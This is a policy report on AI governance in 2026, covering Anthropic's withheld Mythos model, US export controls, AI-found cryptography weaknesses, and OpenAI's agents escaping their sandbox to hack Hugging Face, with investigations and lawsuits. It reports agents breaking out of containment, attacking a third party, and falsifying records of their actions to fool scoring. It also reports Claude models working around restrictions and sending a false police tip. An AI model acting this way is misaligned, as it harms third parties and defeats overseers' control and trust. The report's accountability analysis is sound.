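On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not sell it to the public. The model was good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that use them. The company wanted the people who maintain important software to have time for repairs before the public could buy the same capability. No law required Anthropic to give up these sales, but as a public benefit corporation it is supposed to be free to do so for the sake of safety.

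### Who decided and who got access

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's web page, *Project Glasswing*, lists the partners but doesn't identify the person or committee that made the decision, or state whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust was involved. The evidence also came mostly from the company. Its Frontier Red Team, the staff who attack its models to find out what they can do, published an account of the model's hacking. By Anthropic's count, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

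Some outside evidence soon supported the company. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

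The launch partners were Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and five others. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions working with the US government, among others, before the expansion.

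Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and everyone else had to wait. JPMorganChase could search its systems with the model, while German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the risk it posed to them, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) relayed an antitrust objection that giving a defensive tool only to chosen firms might be an illegal restraint of trade. Access was also uneven inside the US government. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes a rocky rollout for one key cybersecurity agency that had seemed an obvious user. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was using the latest version by June.

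Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that, within weeks of the announcement, unauthorised users were reported to have gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. A company that withholds a model for safety has to keep it secure across all its partners, and in April nobody outside Anthropic was responsible for checking whether Anthropic could do this.

### How strong the evidence was

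Anthropic had a commercial interest in being known for a model too powerful to sell, and sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and separated two skills that the announcement had treated as one. An attacker has to find a mistake in a program's code and then exploit it, by working out the exact inputs that turn the mistake into a break-in.

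Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of it. Comparisons that had rated the two models as equal used an early version of Mythos, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

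It was less clear how much Mythos improved on earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought in much more money for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's real advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

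The public evidence supports Anthropic's caution about exploitation, the more dangerous skill to sell openly. It also suggests that organisations left out of Glasswing could have made a good start with models already on sale. The evidence from the programme is harder to use. Anthropic said in May that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Aspen Digital points out that the company didn't release the underlying data. According to *Policy Pulse*, more than 99 per cent of the first batch had not been fixed when Anthropic announced the model, and a head start does little for defenders who can't fix flaws that quickly.

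### The executive order of 2 June

Just Security's late-April article argued that the public should be relieved by Anthropic's decision to restrict the model but not reassured by it. No regulator could have demanded the restriction, and no government could have stopped the company from selling the model. State laws in California and New York required disclosure but did not let officials halt a release, and the European Union could not yet enforce its rules on such models. Ordinary regulators also could not have made Anthropic help a bank it had left out.

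President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with others, down from 90 in the draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted.

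Under section 3, officials must develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The section rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A separate section sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

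The order therefore did little more than improve the government's information. Its standard is secret, so a company can't publicly contest it and the public can't tell whether a model has met it. The agency that assesses the models also uses them. The order sets no consequences for a model that does badly. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the order in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) and asked Congress to make the reviews mandatory.

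### The ban of 12 June

Officials had until the start of August to design the voluntary framework. Without waiting for it, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a Mythos-class model for general customers with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It also released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to vetted groups.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, placing both models under export controls. The ban covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The government was alarmed by another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and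 Fable AI models* (2026) names Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major Anthropic shareholder, among the companies that reportedly gave warnings.

Although the rule concerned foreigners, Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, including American users such as the NSA. On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations regain access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The *Financial Times* reported that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. In the same weeks OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its newest model, NPR's John Ruwitch reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

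In June the government showed that it could stop a release in a day, using export-control powers that Congress wrote mainly for weapons and sensitive technology. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and outsiders couldn't tell how far the ban was due to the jailbreak and how far to that dispute. The export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, so a court would have been slow to examine the government's reasons. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized the "recurring flip-flopping".

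### A power to pause releases

Just Security proposes a more orderly version of the same power. A regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency, would test a model before general release and could withhold it if the risk exceeded a threshold set in advance by law. That threshold could be the one in California's statute, foreseeable harm of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The regulator could not interfere while a company was training and refining a model. The article also suggests licensing the largest training runs, a requirement governments could enforce through the few firms that make advanced chips or rent out access to them.

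The June ban may be the strongest argument for such a law, which would have required a minister to test the model, apply a public threshold and give reasons. But the threshold would be hard to apply. The NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, so a regulator could plausibly say that almost any good hacking model might cause $1 billion. Epoch AI, working after the fact with two months of public evidence, could settle only one of the two questions it asked about Mythos. A regulator with a few weeks and a company's own data would often have to guess, and the company could be one that the president dislikes.

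A domestic pause also doesn't restrict models developed abroad. If another laboratory publishes the weights of an equally capable model (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone run it), no one can withdraw them. A pause can therefore only gain time, which Glasswing also tried to do.

The proposal has a larger gap because it applies only when a company wants to sell something, and the next dangerous discovery came from unreleased models.

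### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of that cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. A mathematical weakness means reversing them takes less work than people had believed. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that the findings were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

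The public had already heard parts of this. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to move to the newer standards faster, and a joint statement with two other federal offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the newer standards that outside cryptographers judged impractical. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that these announcements confused even specialists, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

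*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the request came some weeks before the rumours began. The companies may not have fully agreed, since their statement included a remark by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

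VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that private talks had gone on since the summer and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this arrangement, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the voluntary review in the June order has become closer to the licensing that the order disclaims. Nobody has published the names of the models, the grounds for rejecting them or any way for a company to appeal.

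### Trusting the companies and the agency

The public has to take the companies' word that the danger is remote and that they reported promptly. Checking the first claim would require the methods, and checking the second would require the dates. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate danger. This is useful confirmation, though it comes from another government agency whose parent organisation intercepts communications. The fall in Bitcoin also shows that anyone with early knowledge of the findings could have made a lot of money by trading on it.

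The NSA is an awkward guardian for such a secret because its job of protecting American systems benefits from repairing a weakness everywhere, while its job of reading foreign communications benefits when others leave the weakness unrepaired. If the agency had stored years of encrypted traffic and learned how to decrypt it, moving to new standards wouldn't protect those messages. There is no evidence that the NSA plans to use these findings, and its public push for faster upgrades suggests that it doesn't, since an agency that only wanted to exploit the flaw would have kept quiet.

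The United States has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't public submits it to a secretariat, which notifies the other agencies so that those with an interest in keeping it secret or disclosing it can say so. An Equities Review Board of officials from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA, then weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The government normally tells the maker within about a week of a decision to disclose, and the board reconsiders each flaw it keeps secret every year.

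All the members work for the president, and the NSA serves as the secretariat. No judge or outside expert takes part. Congress's intelligence committees receive an annual report. The first public count, for 2023, showed that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret, but not how many it was still keeping. The best-known failure predates the charter. The NSA had held on to a Windows flaw for years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. The next month, the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted British hospitals.

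The process fits the December findings badly because it is built around products whose makers can issue a repair, while a weakness in mathematics belongs to no one and affects everyone who uses the method. The charter makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in any cryptography it has approved, so the agency with the most to gain from keeping a flaw secret would also open the case. The charter also lets the government keep a flaw outside the normal review when an agreement with a private partner restricts disclosure. The June order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers give the government access to their models, and those terms could keep a flaw out of the review. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention the process.

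### The case for secrecy

Keeping the methods secret is probably right for now. Researchers who find a browser bug usually tell the maker and wait, typically 90 days, before publishing. But replacing cryptography takes years, because it is built into bank terminals, satellites and hospital equipment that are hard to update. Even naming the affected algorithm would let a rival laboratory direct its own models at it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. That risk is a reason to limit how many people, including overseers, see it.

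History offers some support. In the 1970s IBM designed an encryption standard for the US government and discovered a powerful method of attack while doing so. It kept the method secret at the NSA's request, and the standard was built to resist it. Academics rediscovered the method only around 1990. The public was safer for most of two decades because of something it didn't know. (The NSA also pushed for a shorter key in the same standard, which made it easier to break by brute force, so the episode does not show that the agency only ever used its secrets to protect people.)

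Secrecy is less useful when several people can make the same discovery, and two companies made this one separately within months. Others, not all of them American, may follow, and each time one does, the case for telling defenders more will strengthen. Having more than one company know also limits the NSA, which can't keep a flaw secret if Anthropic or OpenAI could announce it. But both companies want the government's goodwill, as the events of June showed, and would hesitate to defy it.

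The government and the companies could disclose some facts without helping an attacker much. The government could state whether the review board has considered the findings and let a few security-cleared cryptographers chosen by Congress examine them. The companies could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their dated records, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. Once the methods become public, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that the companies had not rewritten their account of what they knew and when they told the government.

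## The Hugging Face attack: what OpenAI had to report and who could investigate

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, and the other was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its products from carrying out attacks. It ran the models as agents in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of the agents got out without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. No one was hurt, but the agents obtained credentials and some internal data and copied four private code repositories.

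### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's side of the incident comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs look for ways round the block on internet access, and some succeed | An internal team sees some of it |
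| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test can go on |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down | Incident responders; the service's supplier hears of the flaw the next day |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion itself |
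| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility | The public |

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. Staff noticed forbidden internet access in May. On 27 June they linked the alert to agents that were passing messages to each other through an internal service, and let the run continue. After the discovery of 5 July they fixed the flaws they had found, but the managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating, and testing resumed within two days. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

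As a result, Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had heard about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

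OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype, and in August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems. But the dates of events before the attack come from OpenAI, and the outsiders who investigated afterwards did not check them.

### Whether the law required a report

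California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal people's personal data from them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in the week of the announcement that no similar public disclosure rule covered a developer whose own AI did the hacking.

The state does have a law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under it, developers must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of an incident, but their laws were not yet in force in July. An analysis by the California State Assembly and the text of the law in AGORA's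 *California SB 53* (2025) set out four categories:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
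- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written shortly after the attack, goes through this list and concludes that OpenAI arguably had nothing to report. The category on weights doesn't apply, since nobody was hurt and the agents were not after OpenAI's weights. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe. "Loss of control" describes the events well, but under this law a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. The remaining category is deception, which requires a report only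 if all three of its conditions hold.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with material they had stolen, which may amount to deceiving OpenAI. But an agent can subvert a control without deceiving anyone, and Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every means available. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later found that some of them had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scoring and not the staff. Because the scoring system belonged to OpenAI, the evidence for deception is now stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

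**The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This excludes only tests meant to bring out the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against assigned targets in a closed environment, not whether the models would evade its controls and attack a third party. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, and their reading fits the text better.

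**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. The attack did limited damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster slightly more likely. But the law's list of conduct that can produce a catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both, so if the attack wasn't evidence of increased risk, it is hard to say what would be, short of a disaster.

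A court might therefore have found that OpenAI had to report, but California said the hack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and officials can dispute a decision not to report only if they hear about the incident some other way. Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition is circular, because a report is meant to start an investigation, but often only an investigation can show whether a model deceived its developer or increased the risk of catastrophe.

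The public would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than the date and a short summary. The provision reproduced by CounselStack lets state officials pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law exempts reports from public records requests. If the 15 days had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. Two weeks before that, it published more than the law would have required, so the gap in the law made little difference to the public in this case. The gap matters more when the victim doesn't notice the attack or doesn't go public.

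In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong, but by September he was saying that the governor had made a mistake in vetoing his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require injury or deception, so the Hugging Face attack would have met its reporting criteria more easily, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk.

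### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI asked two non-profits to examine what its agents had done: METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's report.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, without payment, and concentrated mostly on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repetition. They could describe the scope and general terms of their work as they liked, but OpenAI could redact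 any other non-public information. OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

Under these limits, the investigators could examine why an agent joined the attack, but their job did not include asking why OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June or why a warning from May never reached the right managers. Of the four elements of accountability, they had information and some independence, but no standard to apply to OpenAI and no power to impose a consequence.

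A LessWrong commenter, writing below the forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has, and thought legislators should consider compelling it after sufficiently severe incidents. The NTSB, which investigates American air crashes, sets its own scope, can issue subpoenas and doesn't need the manufacturer's approval to publish. When California later sued OpenAI, the company cited the independent report in its defence.

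There were still good reasons to accept the terms. No law gave METR or Redwood a right of access, so refusing would probably have meant no outside investigation. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents did and let them run very large analyses on them, while its own inquiry was still going on and the evidence was fresh. Some power to redact is reasonable when an account could help someone repeat an attack. To guard against abuse of that power, the investigators agreed on a statement at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. Even the NTSB relies on the manufacturer's engineers to establish the facts, because often nobody else understands the aircraft well enough.

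METR has since asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Amodei proposed a larger step in September, which was to give permanent access to outsiders who work inside a company.

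### Subpoenas and the Federal Trade Commission

Public officials with legal powers were slower to act than the invited researchers, but OpenAI could not choose the officials' questions. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general, in a letter issued by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its environment was actually isolated. They told it to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk tests, and said it might have broken state and federal consumer protection laws, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Such a letter can't force a company to stop testing, but a company that expects to be sued would take a serious risk by destroying records after receiving one.

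Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall followed with a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's subpoena came around the end of September. It concerned a series of incidents, not just the one in July, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide investigation. In October 2026 CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the commission was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month Axios reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, warns that such investigations can take years. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first unfair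 or deceptive practice. Instead, it usually negotiates an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An FTC order on AI testing might therefore be most useful against a second incident.

Hacking is also a federal crime, but only if someone intentionally gains access without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. The agents' intentions don't count, for the reason Veitch gives, so state officials sued over what the company did and knew.

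### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on 16 November, bringing two claims under laws much older than AI. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, an activity that unreasonably interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community.

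The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of rogue AI running amok and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job had covered models hacking through infrastructure to reach their goals.

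According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the figure is higher than anything OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. METR had documented 44 incidents across all the major developers, though it may have counted differently. The complaint also covers a June intrusion into Australian government websites holding health data, and California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

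Bonta's office had quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior people but still needed subpoenas. According to the complaint, the subpoenas yielded a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that detailed questions about the other incidents remained unanswered.

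OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company had stonewalled. He told Myrow that it had briefed the office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his statement that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that, he said, every major laboratory has found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards.

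The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person misled as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done.

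The nuisance claim is powerful but uncertain. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta will probably have to prove similar knowledge, and OpenAI can answer that its staff misjudged some alerts and its managers didn't understand them. Other courts have resisted applying nuisance law to whole industries. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. As of mid-November 2026 no court had ruled on either of California's claims.

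### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

Pusateri had a point about the other laboratories. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model. Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed no such failure, though KQED noted that this didn't mean none had happened. In Anthropic's early example, a researcher challenged a version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it did so, then went further than asked. By November, NPR reports, both Anthropic and Meta had said that their AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

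Anthropic gave more detail in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

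In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to October accounts in Fortune and The Business Times. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself, but the police had no reason to think an AI company was behind the tip and could learn this only from Anthropic. A false tip that hurts nobody is also far outside the four categories in California's law.

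Anthropic found these actions by reviewing its models' past behaviour and published them although no law required it to. It deserves credit for that, as OpenAI does for disclosing cases beyond Hugging Face. But each company chose what to look for, which cases to describe and how to characterise the harm, so the number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looked. A developer that reported nothing might have better controls or weaker monitoring. The major companies have since signed a non-binding agreement on responsible development, organised by the White House.

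### What a lawsuit can and cannot do

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. No existing reporting duty gives a state either of these. Discovery could, for example, reveal what the foundation's Safety and Security Committee knew about the tests in May and June, which neither August report was meant to establish. A nuisance claim also doesn't require a statute that anticipated the problem.

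A settlement could end the case before much of this became public. Lawsuits are also slow. Local governments in California began the lead paint litigation in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. By METR's measurements, the length of task that AI can complete was doubling every few months in 2026, so a court order won after even three years might regulate a kind of testing that was no longer done.

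Lawsuits also put candid companies at some disadvantage. California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures in its complaint, so a cautious lawyer at another laboratory might now advise publishing less. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would remove some of that disadvantage, and Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. Similarly, in aviation, lawyers can't use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, so that people have less reason to hold back from investigators.

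The main advantage of a reporting duty is that it can apply before anyone is hurt, and to incidents that have no plaintiff. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events that show dangerous capabilities or a failure of safety or security, even if they cause no harm. To limit the burden, most reports would be periodic, with a short initial notice in urgent cases. They warn that badly designed rules could encourage developers to test less so that they find fewer problems they have to report.

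Whether such a rule would have prevented the Hugging Face attack depends on which discovery started the deadline. With California's 15-day deadline, a report on the discoveries of 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A report on the internet access that staff noticed around 26 May would have been due about 10 June, a month before the attack began. But the team that saw the problem in May would have had to recognise it as reportable, and even in July the managers responsible for incidents didn't grasp its significance. Even with a report, the Office of Emergency Services would have had no power to order OpenAI to stop testing.

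## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Through reporting laws, officials learn what a company has noticed and written down. Outside evaluators working inside the company can also look for what it missed. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give some evaluators this access. What these evaluators can find and how much of it the public will hear depend on the terms they negotiated with the companies.

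### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer never intended. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low in July. One of the eight claims in its argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they could do little harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given how Anthropic trains and tests its models, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it did occur.

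METR reviewed this chapter in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

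The reviewers accepted Anthropic's answer but not much of the reasoning behind it. They agreed that the model is harmless because it is weak, which will become less true as models improve. Good aims or good safeguards might keep even a stronger model safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge the report's argument but could not independently check its account of the underlying tests and records. Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, but if it had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed.

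### Evaluations, audits and inspections

An evaluation tests a model, usually to see what it can do. An audit checks whether an organisation's conduct or claims meet a standard, so the auditor needs access to records and staff as well as the model. An inspector has legal authority to enter a company and demand evidence without its consent. Frontier AI companies in the United States have had many evaluations and a few partial audits, but nobody yet has a general power to inspect them.

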